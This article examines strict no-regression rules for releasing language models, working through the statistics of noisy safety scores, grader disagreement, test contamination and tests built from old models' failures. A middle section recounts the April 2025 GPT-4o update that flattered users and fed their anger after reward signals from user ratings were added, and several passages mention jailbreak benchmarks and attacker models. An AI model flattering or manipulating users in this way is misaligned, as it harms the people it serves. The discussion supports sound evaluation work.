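# Strict no-regression rules and noisy AI safety metrics

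## What is a strict no-regression rule, and why would anyone adopt one?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, release new versions every few months. They test each new version for safety before release, then have to decide whether the results are good enough. One way to decide is to compare the new model (the candidate) with the model it would replace (the baseline), and block the release if the candidate scores lower on any safety metric. This is a strict no-regression rule. In software engineering, a "regression" is when something that used to work gets worse. The rule blocks the release no matter how small the drop is or what the candidate does better.

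### Strict priority

Suppose the baseline solves 50% of a set of hard programming tasks and the candidate solves 80%. The two models tie on eleven safety metrics, but on a twelfth the baseline responds safely 95.0% of the time and the candidate 94.9%. If safety has strict priority, coding performance matters only between models that tie exactly on safety, so the candidate loses. It would still lose if it solved every programming task, or if the safety gap were only 0.01 percentage points.

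This kind of ranking is called lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines it for lists of numbers. One compares two lists entry by entry from the top and orders them by the first entry on which they differ.

A weighted total can't give safety strict priority. Suppose a model's total is its coding score plus *w* times its safety score. If a new model gains 30 points in coding and loses 0.1 points in safety, the baseline has the higher total for any *w* above 300. If the safety loss is 0.01 points, *w* has to exceed 3,000, and for every *w*, however large, some safety loss is small enough for the coding gain to outweigh it. Strict priority therefore violates Continuity, an axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational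 choice. Under Continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Shakerinava and colleagues keep Continuity for safe outcomes only. They add an axiom named Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every prospect without it. That is a strong assumption and invites philosophical objections, but strict priority is workable in engineering. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) built training algorithms that maximise a first reward signal, and a second only as far as the first permits, and used them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

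Like a lexicographic ranking, a no-regression rule does not allow trade-offs, but the two aren't quite the same. To rank models lexicographically on twelve safety metrics, a developer would have to order the metrics by priority, and then the smallest gain on the first would outweigh any loss on the second. A no-regression rule gives all twelve equal priority. It also only excludes some candidates, leaving the choice among the rest to other considerations.

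The European Union has a condition that is nearly a strict no-regression rule. It appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model if, among other conditions, its scores on certain capability benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's. Lower scores count as safer because the benchmarks measure what a model could do, including dangerous skills. The scores have to meet the condition only "within a negligible margin of error", and developers must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors. A model that fails the condition may still reach the market, but its developer loses exemptions, such as the one from independent outside testing.

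### From prompts to a score

A safety metric starts with a list of prompts, such as 300 requests that touch on self-harm. The tester gives each prompt to the model and records the output. A grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each output safe or unsafe, and the metric is the share labeled safe. The documentation for aiXamine's *Simple Safety Tests*, a public test, describes the same steps.

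Developers' own tests follow the same pattern with harder prompts. The main prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, represent difficult conversations from real use, and the testers built the set around cases that existing models weren't yet handling well. The score is a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within company policy. Because the prompts are deliberately hard, the scores don't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that its evaluations are "subject to some variation".

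Part of the variation comes from the model, which usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe answer the next. The rest comes from the prompts, since 300 requests are a small sample of the ways people might ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The test estimates the model's true average score over that population, and the standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. For a share *s* of *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

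Suppose a developer tests two models in 12 safety categories, with 300 prompts in each, and both models have a true safety rate of 95% in every category. The standard error of one model's score in one category is √(0.95 × 0.05/300), or about 1.3 percentage points, which is roughly four prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score, so for a measured score of 95% it is about 92.5% to 97.5%. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

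A release decision depends on the difference between two models' scores. The tester can measure that difference somewhat more precisely by giving both models the same prompts, as Miller recommends, because prompts on which the two verdicts agree cancel out. Suppose the verdicts differ on 6% of prompts (the flip probability), or 18 prompts in 300 on average. If the candidate does better on nine of them and worse on nine, the scores tie. If it does better on eight and worse on ten, its score falls by two prompts, or 0.67 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.06/300), or about 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 if each model had been given a separate set of prompts.

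Even this may be optimistic, since the formula assumes that the prompts are independent. When a test contains groups of related questions, the true error can be much larger. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found it was about three times what the simple formula gives.

### Two readings of one rule

Stated exactly, the rule is really two rules. For each safety metric *i*, numbered from 1 to *k*, Tᵢ is a model's true safe rate and Sᵢ is its measured score. C denotes the candidate and B the baseline.

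- **True rates:** release C only if Tᵢ(C) ≥ Tᵢ(B) for every *i* from 1 to *k*.
- **Measured scores:** release C only if Sᵢ(C) ≥ Sᵢ(B) for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

A person who cares about safety wants no regression in the true rates, but that condition can't be applied because nobody observes a true rate. The same condition on measured scores is easy to apply. A company that writes "no regression on any safety metric" into its policy has in practice adopted the measured version, perhaps while thinking of true rates.

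The rule can make two kinds of error. A false block happens when it stops a candidate that is actually no less safe than the baseline. In the example above, the two models are equally safe by construction, so every block is a false block, and an eight-to-ten split in one of the twelve categories is enough to cause one. A false pass happens when the rule lets through a candidate whose true safety loss is larger than the rule is meant to allow. The strict rule is meant to allow no loss, so passing a candidate with any real loss is a false pass. If the candidate's true rate in one category is 94% and the baseline's is 95%, the measured scores in that category will show no fall a little over one time in four.

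### The case for strictness

A strict no-regression rule is blunt, but it prevents gains elsewhere from offsetting a loss in safety. The usual alternative, weighing safety against everything else, allows this. Suppose a company gives safety nine times the weight of coding, which sounds cautious. The 30-point coding gain from the earlier example would then offset a safety loss of up to 3.3 points. In a category where the baseline is safe 95% of the time, the share of unsafe answers could rise by two-thirds, from 5% to 8.3%, and the candidate would still match the baseline's overall score.

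The weights are also easy to change. At ninety-nine to one, the same coding gain offsets a safety loss of only 0.3 points. Both ratios sound responsible, so a team that sees the results before setting the weights can pick the one that allows the launch. A team under deadline might do this because it sincerely believes the new model is better. A strict rule has no weights to adjust after the results are in, though the team could still adjust the metrics.

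A strict rule is also easier to audit. An outsider only has to compare two sets of twelve scores, whereas checking a weighted decision requires reconstructing why the developer chose those weights. But this argument supports only a rule about measured scores. The objection to trading safety for coding ability is about real losses of safety, which an auditor could miss even after confirming that no score fell.

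### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a concrete example of why people worry about commercial pressure. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The company's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025.

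OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test material, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. The A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions and usage with those of other users, suggested that people liked it. But some of the expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

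The warning may have been plainer than that account suggests. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. It also reported that users of the winning version were more likely to return daily, and that when OpenAI made its decision, "performance metrics won out over vibes".

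Daily return can reflect both commercial value and usefulness to users, which is partly why it is hard to weigh. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends tracking it on the ground that people come back to a product that is useful to them, and denies that the aim is to hold their attention. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

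Something similar had already happened in training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights. Among other changes, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to formally consider behaviour issues, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, "as blocking concerns". It said it would block launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B tests looked good. Until then, the safety evaluations that could stop a launch had dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress. By September 2026 it was also reporting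 alignment evaluations that could block even the internal use of its Astra models. But the May 2025 promise did not commit OpenAI to blocking a launch whenever a score fell. It left people to judge what counted as a behaviour problem, "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", which if anything was a move away from deciding by numbers alone.

A strict no-regression rule would probably not have stopped the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the versions that reached A/B testing were the ones that had scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. There was no sycophancy score, so the rule would have blocked the update only if some existing safety score had dropped, and neither account mentions a drop.

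The choice of baseline would also have caused trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI went back to, released in late March, was itself too sycophantic, and that the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Even if a sycophancy metric had existed, a no-regression rule that used this version as its baseline would have let through any later model that was just as sycophantic.

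## How often does the strict rule block a model that is no less safe?

A strict rule that covers many metrics almost always blocks a model that is no less safe. In the example with 12 safety categories and 300 prompts in each, the rule blocks a candidate that is exactly as safe as the baseline more than 99.9% of the time, and one that is one percentage point safer in every category about 94% of the time. Both figures depend on the random error in each safety score and on how the chance of at least one unlucky score grows across the 12 categories.

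### Where the random error comes from

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, the error from the choice of prompts, from prediction noise, the error from the model's varying answers. By the law of total variance, the total variance is the variance across prompts of the model's average result on each prompt (data noise) plus the average variance of its results on a single prompt (prediction noise). Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

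Running the same test again doesn't show how much the score depends on which prompts were chosen. Suppose a model always answers 95% of all possible prompts safely and always fails on the other 5%. It will get the same score every time on the same 300 prompts, so the test looks perfectly reliable. With another 300 prompts, the score could easily be 93% or 97%.

Data noise is worst in small tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open-weight models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Each of its 11 hazard categories has only 24 base prompts, so one unsafe answer moves a model's score in a category by 4.2 percentage points. Before any jailbreak, the models answered 11.08% of the prompts unsafely. At that rate, the standard error of one model's score in one category is about 6.4 points. That calculation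 treats the prompts as a random sample, which Maple and colleagues say they are not. The lowest rate in any category, 1.56% for violent crimes, is three unsafe answers out of 192 from all eight models.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much the answers vary. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is (at zero, the model always picks the most likely one), and the seed is the number that starts the random draws. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. When the temperature was fixed at 1 and only the seed changed, 13% to 24% did.

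A request counts as unstable here if any run gets a different label, whereas the flip probability compares only two tests. But Larsen also gives the average share of runs that got the most common label, which allows a rough conversion. If five runs split four to one, for example, two of them picked at random disagree 40% of the time. On that basis, two runs of the same model at temperature 1 would get different labels on roughly 5% to 15% of requests. The figure would be lower with two labels instead of three. The 6% flip probability in the running example is therefore about what a developer might see when comparing a small model with itself.

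The instability also varies greatly by subject. In Larsen's data, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were highly unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the most common label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were highly unstable. A safety test that covers both subjects would need a separate standard error for each.

Some jailbreak tests count an attack as successful if at least one of several attempts works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that repeating attempts in this way changes what the success rate measures. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt 5% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. A candidate tested with ten attempts per prompt therefore can't fairly be compared with a baseline tested with one.

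### Why temperature zero doesn't remove it

Setting the temperature to zero makes single answers more stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one run at temperature zero agreed with the majority of five runs on 98.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

But lowering the temperature moves some of the noise from the model's answers to the choice of prompts. A model that answers one prompt safely 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at temperature zero, always answer the first safely and never the second. The result then depends more on which prompts the tester happened to draw. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, recounts a true/false example of Miller's in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction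 noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same.

Temperature zero does not make a model fully repeatable either. Computers round their numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that these errors accumulate, and that the same model can respond differently depending on the hardware, the software and even the batch of requests the server is processing. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the rest of the answer diverges. *GYROval* cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With software that makes the result independent of the batch, all 1,000 were identical.

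Most differences in wording leave the safety verdict unchanged. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran three small models on the same prompts under different batch conditions. Under automatic scoring, the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. One person then reviewed 63 candidate cases by hand and found 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. In a rerun of 55 suspect cases, 22 label changes recurred with ordinary software and none with batch-independent software, which is good evidence that batching caused them.

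A rate of 0.16% amounts to about 0.5 flips in 300 prompts, far fewer than the 18 in the running example. The flips may also lean in one direction. Over the 15 models, Kadadekar counted 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. A developer who tests the two models on different server settings could therefore introduce a small difference unrelated to the models.

### Graders and related prompts

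The grader adds noise too, even when the answer stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two fixed answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that language models often rate the same text differently from one run to the next.

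Those rates probably overstate the problem for safety tests. Yagubyan picked pairs of answers that were close in quality, and choosing consistently between two good answers is harder than recognising a plain refusal. Larsen's data allow a more direct check, because some models gave word-for-word the same answer more than once. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and to 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. At the higher rate, the grader alone would cause about 11 flips in 300 prompts.

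Two graders disagree with each other more than one grader does with itself. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges give contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that how much they disagree depends on the safety criterion. Larsen found that two graders agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. One grader called 87.0% of the answers refusals and the other 80.4%. A developer who switched graders between the baseline's test and the candidate's could therefore see the refusal rate fall by more than six points with no change in the model. A shift like that is systematic, so it would not average out over repeated tests. People also disagree. When nine reviewers judged the same 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, the reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect.

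Finally, large tests often contain many variants of the same few requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) turned 200 harmful requests into a test of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, with up to 15 harmful variants of each request in each language. This helps find weaknesses that appear only in some languages. But a model that mishandles one variant will often mishandle the others, so a set of variants is only as informative as a smaller number of independent prompts.

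A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If prompts come in families of *m*, and results within a family have correlation *r*, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent prompts. Suppose a developer makes 300 prompts by writing 15 variants of each of 20 requests, and the differences between the two models' results have a correlation of 0.3 within each family. The variance is then 5.2 times as large, so the test is as informative as one with 58 independent prompts, and the standard error of the difference rises from 1.4 points to 3.2. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but the increase in standard error is in line with the threefold increase that Miller found on a reading test.

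### The error in a difference

To calculate the standard error of 1.4 points for a difference on shared prompts, let *D* be +1 for each prompt where only the candidate's answer is safe, −1 where only the baseline's is, and 0 where both answers are safe or both are unsafe. The difference between the two scores is the average of *D* over all the prompts.

Let *u* be the probability that *D* is +1 and *d* the probability that it is −1. The flip probability is *p* = *u* + *d*, and the true difference in safety is δ = *u* − *d*. Since *D*² equals 1 on every flip and 0 otherwise, its average is *p*, so the variance of *D* is *p* − δ². For equally safe models δ is zero and the variance is simply the flip probability, a result that Kübler and colleagues derive and call curious. Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the variance by *n*, so:

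standard error of the difference = √(*p*/*n*)

If each model had its own prompts, the two errors would be independent and their variances would add. For two models with the same true safe rate *s*, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates would be √(2*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). With *s* = 95% and *n* = 300, this is √(0.095/300), or 1.78 percentage points.

The number 0.095 is the probability that the two verdicts on a shared prompt would differ if they were unrelated (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Shared prompts reduce the error to the extent that the verdicts differ less often than that. In the running example, both answers are safe on 92% of prompts and both are unsafe on 2%, so the verdicts differ on only 6%. If the verdicts were unrelated, both answers would be unsafe on only 0.25% of prompts. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer from one model is therefore more likely to get one from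 the other, and prompts where both answers are unsafe don't affect the difference between the scores. With separate sets of prompts, one model could score lower just because its set had more hard prompts.

Pairing can help much more on other kinds of tests. Kübler and colleagues study models that developers have compressed to reduce running costs. On ordinary benchmarks, such models are typically right about half the time, and on about 10% of questions only one of the two models, compressed or original, is right. Ignoring the pairing would inflate the estimated standard error by a factor of about 2.2, compared with only 1.26 in the running example.

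A rule of thumb from Wang suggests that 6% is about the right flip probability for two different models. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to *s*(1 − *s*). For a safe rate of 95%, this gives 0.0475, or a flip probability of just under 5%. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, mostly coding and mathematics, so it may not hold for refusals. Wang also found that averaging several answers per question can reduce the standard error a lot. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the standard error of a difference was typically about 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging.

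### Twelve chances to fail

In one category of the running example, each of the 300 prompts favours the candidate with probability 0.03, favours the baseline with probability 0.03, and otherwise makes no difference. The two scores tie about 9.5% of the time. Because the models are equally safe, a fall and a rise are equally likely, and the chance of a fall is (1 − 0.095)/2, or about 0.45.

The candidate therefore avoids a fall in any given category with probability 0.547. If the errors in the 12 categories are independent, it avoids a fall in all of them with probability 0.547¹², or about 0.0007. The rule then blocks all but about one in 1,400 equally safe candidates.

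On average, the candidate would score lower in between five and six of the 12 categories, and its largest fall would be about 2.3 points, or seven prompts. A reviewer who didn't know that the models were equally safe could easily take that fall for a real problem in that category and start looking for its cause.

Now suppose the candidate is truly one point safer in every category, with a safe rate of 96% against the baseline's 95%. If the flip probability is still 6%, the probability that only the candidate answers a given prompt safely is 0.035, and the probability that only the baseline does is 0.025. On average, the candidate gives three more safe answers per category than the baseline, but the standard error of that difference is more than four, so the candidate still scores lower in any one category about 20% of the time. It has about a 94% chance of scoring lower in at least one of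 12 categories. To have an even chance of release, a candidate would have to be about two points safer in every category, which means cutting unsafe answers from 5% to around 3%.

Related prompts make this worse. With the families of 15 variants described above, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the rule would block a candidate more than 99% of the time even if it were one point safer everywhere.

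The rule catches real losses in safety, and someone who cares mainly about safety might accept many false blocks in return. A candidate that is one point less safe in every category would pass only about once in five million tests. But the rule also blocks nearly every candidate that is just as safe, so a block is almost no evidence that anything is wrong. Passing is strong evidence in the candidate's favour, but so few candidates would pass that the rule would stop most releases.

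Submitting the baseline as its own candidate is a simple way to check any release rule for this problem. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, did this with a statistical test for changes in a model's behaviour. They generated two sets of answers from the same model with different random seeds, scored them for toxicity and recorded how often the test flagged a change. They repeated this 24 times for each of three models, with up to 4,000 samples each time, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The strict rule, by contrast, would block the baseline more than 99.9% of the time if two runs of it differed on 6% of prompts.

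Even tiny errors can make the rule block a model that is no less safe. Suppose the developer runs the baseline twice at temperature zero and the only verdicts that change are the ones Kadadekar traced to batching, at the corrected rate of 0.16%. Each category would average about half a changed verdict, and the second run would tie with the first in about two-thirds of the categories. Across 12 categories, the rule would still block the model about 90% of the time.

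### If the categories rise and fall together

These calculations treat the errors in the 12 categories as independent. That is a fair starting point if each category has its own prompts, because an unlucky draw of prompts about weapons doesn't affect the draw of prompts about self-harm. But categories sometimes share material. Maple and colleagues, for example, test all their hazard categories with the same set of attacks. If a candidate is weak against one of those attacks, its scores could fall in many categories at once, even if it is no weaker than the baseline against jailbreaks in general. Errors are also linked when a developer computes several metrics from the same answers.

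Correlation between categories reduces false blocks, because unlucky results tend to occur in the same tests, so more tests show no fall in any category. The table shows how often the rule blocks a candidate when every pair of categories has the same correlation. It uses a normal approximation to the errors.

| Correlation between category errors | Equally safe candidate | Candidate one point safer everywhere |
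|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 46% |
| 1 | 45% | 20% |

With a correlation of 1, the twelve categories act like a single one, and the rule still blocks an equally safe candidate 45% of the time. No positive correlation gives a lower rate. The correlations here are only between random errors. A training change that makes a model safer in every category would also move the scores together, but that counts as a true difference in the table.

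### More prompts don't help an equally safe model

A larger sample reduces random error but makes the rule slightly stricter for two equally safe models. Ten times as many prompts, for example, would reduce the standard error in each category from 1.41 points to 0.45.

This is because the rule counts any drop in a score, however small. With more prompts, the score difference between two equally safe models shrinks, but it is still negative as often as it is positive. Exact ties also become rarer. For a large test, the chance of a tie is approximately 1/√(2π*np*), so quadrupling the number of prompts halves it. As ties disappear, the chance of a lower score in any one category approaches one half. With 12 independent categories, an equally safe candidate's chance of passing approaches 1 in 4,096.

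| Prompts per category | Chance of a lower score in one category, equally safe | Rule blocks equally safe candidate | Rule blocks candidate one point safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.5% | 98.9% | 97% |
| 300 | 45.3% | 99.93% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% | 99.96% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 48.5% | 99.97% | 13% |

The strict rule gives developers an incentive to use smaller tests, even though these are worse at detecting a real loss of safety. An equally safe candidate passes about once in 94 tests with 24 prompts per category, but only about once in 1,400 with 300. Averaging several answers to each prompt makes such a candidate less likely to pass, because it allows fractional scores and so makes ties rarer.

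The last column shows that a larger test helps a candidate that is truly safer. If the candidate is one point safer in every category, about 4,000 prompts per category would reduce the chance of a false block to 5%. The number of prompts needed is proportional to the inverse square of the safety lead, so a candidate that is 0.1 points safer in every category would need about 400,000 per category. Many updates aim to improve something other than safety, and their true safety rates may be very close to the baseline's. Some candidates will be too close to the baseline for the rule to tell them apart, however large the test is.

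### What happens when scores never tie

The same loss of ties undermines strict priority as a way of ranking models. Strict priority lets coding decide only between models that tie on safety. Even if many models are equally safe, their safety scores rarely tie, so coding rarely affects the ranking.

Suppose a developer combines the 12 categories into one safety score based on all 3,600 prompts, and ranks models by that score first and coding second. Two equally safe models would tie on the safety score only 2.7% of the time. In the other 97.3% of cases, chance would decide which ranked first. A model that solved 50% of the programming tasks would therefore rank above an equally safe one that solved 80% almost half the time. Rounding the safety scores to whole percentages would restore some ties, but scores of 94.4% and 94.6% would still become 94% and 95%.

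If the developer instead ranked the 12 categories by priority, the first category would decide about 90% of comparisons. The second would matter in fewer than one in ten, the third in fewer than one in a hundred, and coding, ranked thirteenth, in fewer than one in a trillion. For two equally safe models, the outcome would depend almost entirely on random error in the top-ranked category.

Under a no-regression rule, no single category has this much influence, but coding ability still has almost no effect on which model is released. Suppose a developer has ten candidates, all exactly as safe as the baseline, and plans to release the best at coding among those that pass. The chance that at least one passes is at most 0.7%. If one does, it will probably be the only one, and the developer will have to release it even if it is bad at coding.

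## What if the error is not random?

The errors described so far raise a score as often as they lower it, and they shrink as the test grows. Other errors favour the same model every time. If some test prompts were in one model's training data, that model will do better on them no matter how many times the developer repeats the test, and the advantage will count as safety under a strict rule.

### Bias and noise

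Let δ again be the true difference in safety between the candidate and the baseline. Let *b*(C) be the candidate's bias, meaning the amount by which its average score over many repeated tests would exceed its true safe rate, and let *b*(B) be the baseline's. Then:

measured difference = δ + (*b*(C) − *b*(B)) + noise

Adding prompts reduces the noise, which has the standard error √(*p*/*n*) from the last section, but not the bias, which doesn't depend on *n*. A bias that both models share cancels when they are compared, so the problem is anything in the test that affects the two models differently. Submitting the baseline as its own candidate is a good check for random false blocks, but it can't reveal this problem because both copies have the same bias.

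### A leaked test

Suppose the baseline and the candidate both have a true safe rate of 80% on some metric, but 20% of the metric's prompts leaked into the baseline's training data, and the baseline passes all of those. The baseline's average score is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80%, or 84%. The candidate was not trained on the leaked prompts, so it averages 80% and appears to have lost four points, though it is just as safe.

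The table shows how often the candidate scores lower on this one metric. The calculation uses a normal approximation and assumes the two verdicts differ on 16% of the prompts that did not leak, in line with Wang's rule of thumb.

| Prompts | Equally safe candidate, no leak | Equally safe candidate, leak into baseline | Candidate three points safer, leak into baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 80% | 55% |
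| 300 | 47% | 95% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | 99% |

In the last column, the candidate is truly safe on 83% of prompts, but its average score is one point below the baseline's inflated 84%. A larger test would help this candidate if there were no leak, but with the leak it makes a false block more likely.

That holds only if the extra prompts leaked at the same rate as the first ones. If the developer adds 2,700 newly written prompts to a 300-prompt test in which 60 prompts had leaked, the leaked share falls to 2% and the bias to 0.4 points.

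In general, if a share *c* of the prompts leaked and the model passes all of them, its measured safe rate is too high by *c*(1 − *s*), where *s* is its true safe rate. The bias is therefore largest on hard tests, where *s* is low. In the running example, where both models are safe on 95% of prompts, a 20% leak into the baseline makes the new model look only one point worse, but that raises its chance of scoring lower in a single category from 45% to 73%.

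Leaking test prompts into the candidate's training data is more dangerous, because it hides real losses in safety. Suppose the candidate's true safe rate is 76% and the baseline's is 80%. If the candidate has seen 20% of the prompts and passes all of those, plus 76% of the rest, its expected score is 80.8%, so it appears slightly safer than the baseline. On a test of 300 prompts, the leak raises the candidate's chance of passing the no-regression rule from about 5% to about 66%.

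If the same test prompts leaked into both models' training data, the models always tie on those prompts. This doesn't create a false loss, but it makes a real one look smaller. If 20% of the prompts leaked, a true loss of four points shows up as 3.2.

### Does this happen in safety tests?

Contamination is common in tests of general ability. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an analysis for GPT-3 that flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. It also describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, through which even access-restricted tests can reach a model. If so, a candidate trained on more recent data than the baseline will often have seen more of a public test, and this bias will tend to hide losses.

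No published study seems to have directly documented safety-test prompts leaking into a leading model's training data and raising its score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that a safety filter did far worse on new private prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts also framed their requests differently, which could explain the drop.

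The few overlap checks have mostly found no matching text. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) searched its fine-tuning data for passages from two agent-safety benchmarks and found no shared run of ten words. *HARC* (2026) found that one of its safety training sets covered the same topics as its attack tests but contained none of the exact prompts. These checks covered only fine-tuning data, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that text matching can miss paraphrases. Outsiders can't run even this check on most commercial models because developers often keep their training data private, as *SDEval* (2025) points out.

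Leaks may also have smaller effects than in the example, because a harmful request has no solution to memorise, whereas a leaked mathematics problem often comes with one. Seeing the request in a published list may not change how a model responds. The score should rise more if the developer's safety training pairs that request, or a close copy, with a refusal. If the baseline in the example passed only half of the leaked prompts that it would otherwise have failed, its bias would be two points instead of four.

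### Tests built from the old model's failures

A developer who wants a hard test will naturally collect prompts that the current model handles badly, which favors the next model. In the running example, both models fail on 2% of prompts and only the baseline fails on another 3%. If the tester keeps just the prompts that the baseline failed, the baseline scores zero and the candidate scores 60%, even though the two are equally safe across all prompts. If such prompts make up a tenth of a larger test, they give the candidate a six-point advantage.

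Rerunning the baseline would reduce that lead, because its answers vary and it will pass some prompts it failed the first time. The remaining lead comes from prompts that the baseline fails consistently and the candidate doesn't. Those improvements are real, but the test has no matching set of prompts that the candidate fails and the baseline passes.

Several of the tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra have this structure. One is the main set of difficult conversations, which the company calls its challenging prompts. Another tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, and one of its two measures is how often the new model repeated the flagged error. A third is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI calls the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that set "expected".

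Half of the jailbreak prompts came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This guards against a form of contamination, where Astra does well only because it was trained on that attacker's style. It doesn't address selection, because the prompts still favour the new model if the held-out attacker was also aimed at past models.

Another of OpenAI's tests is fairer in this respect because its attackers read each model's replies and adapt their attacks over several turns. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, again with attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement, but it makes the size of the gain on the fixed set hard to interpret.

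Under a no-regression rule, this bias mostly causes false passes, but it can cause false alarms once the new model becomes the baseline. If a developer trains a model until it handles a collection of old failures and then keeps testing with the same collection, the next candidate has to match a predecessor that was trained on it.

### When the grader decides

A grader's errors do little harm if they occur at the same rates for both models. Suppose that, for each model, the grader labels a share *f* of safe answers unsafe and a share *m* of unsafe answers safe. If the true difference between the models is δ, the measured difference is δ(1 − *f* − *m*) on average. This is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign as long as *f* and *m* add up to less than one.

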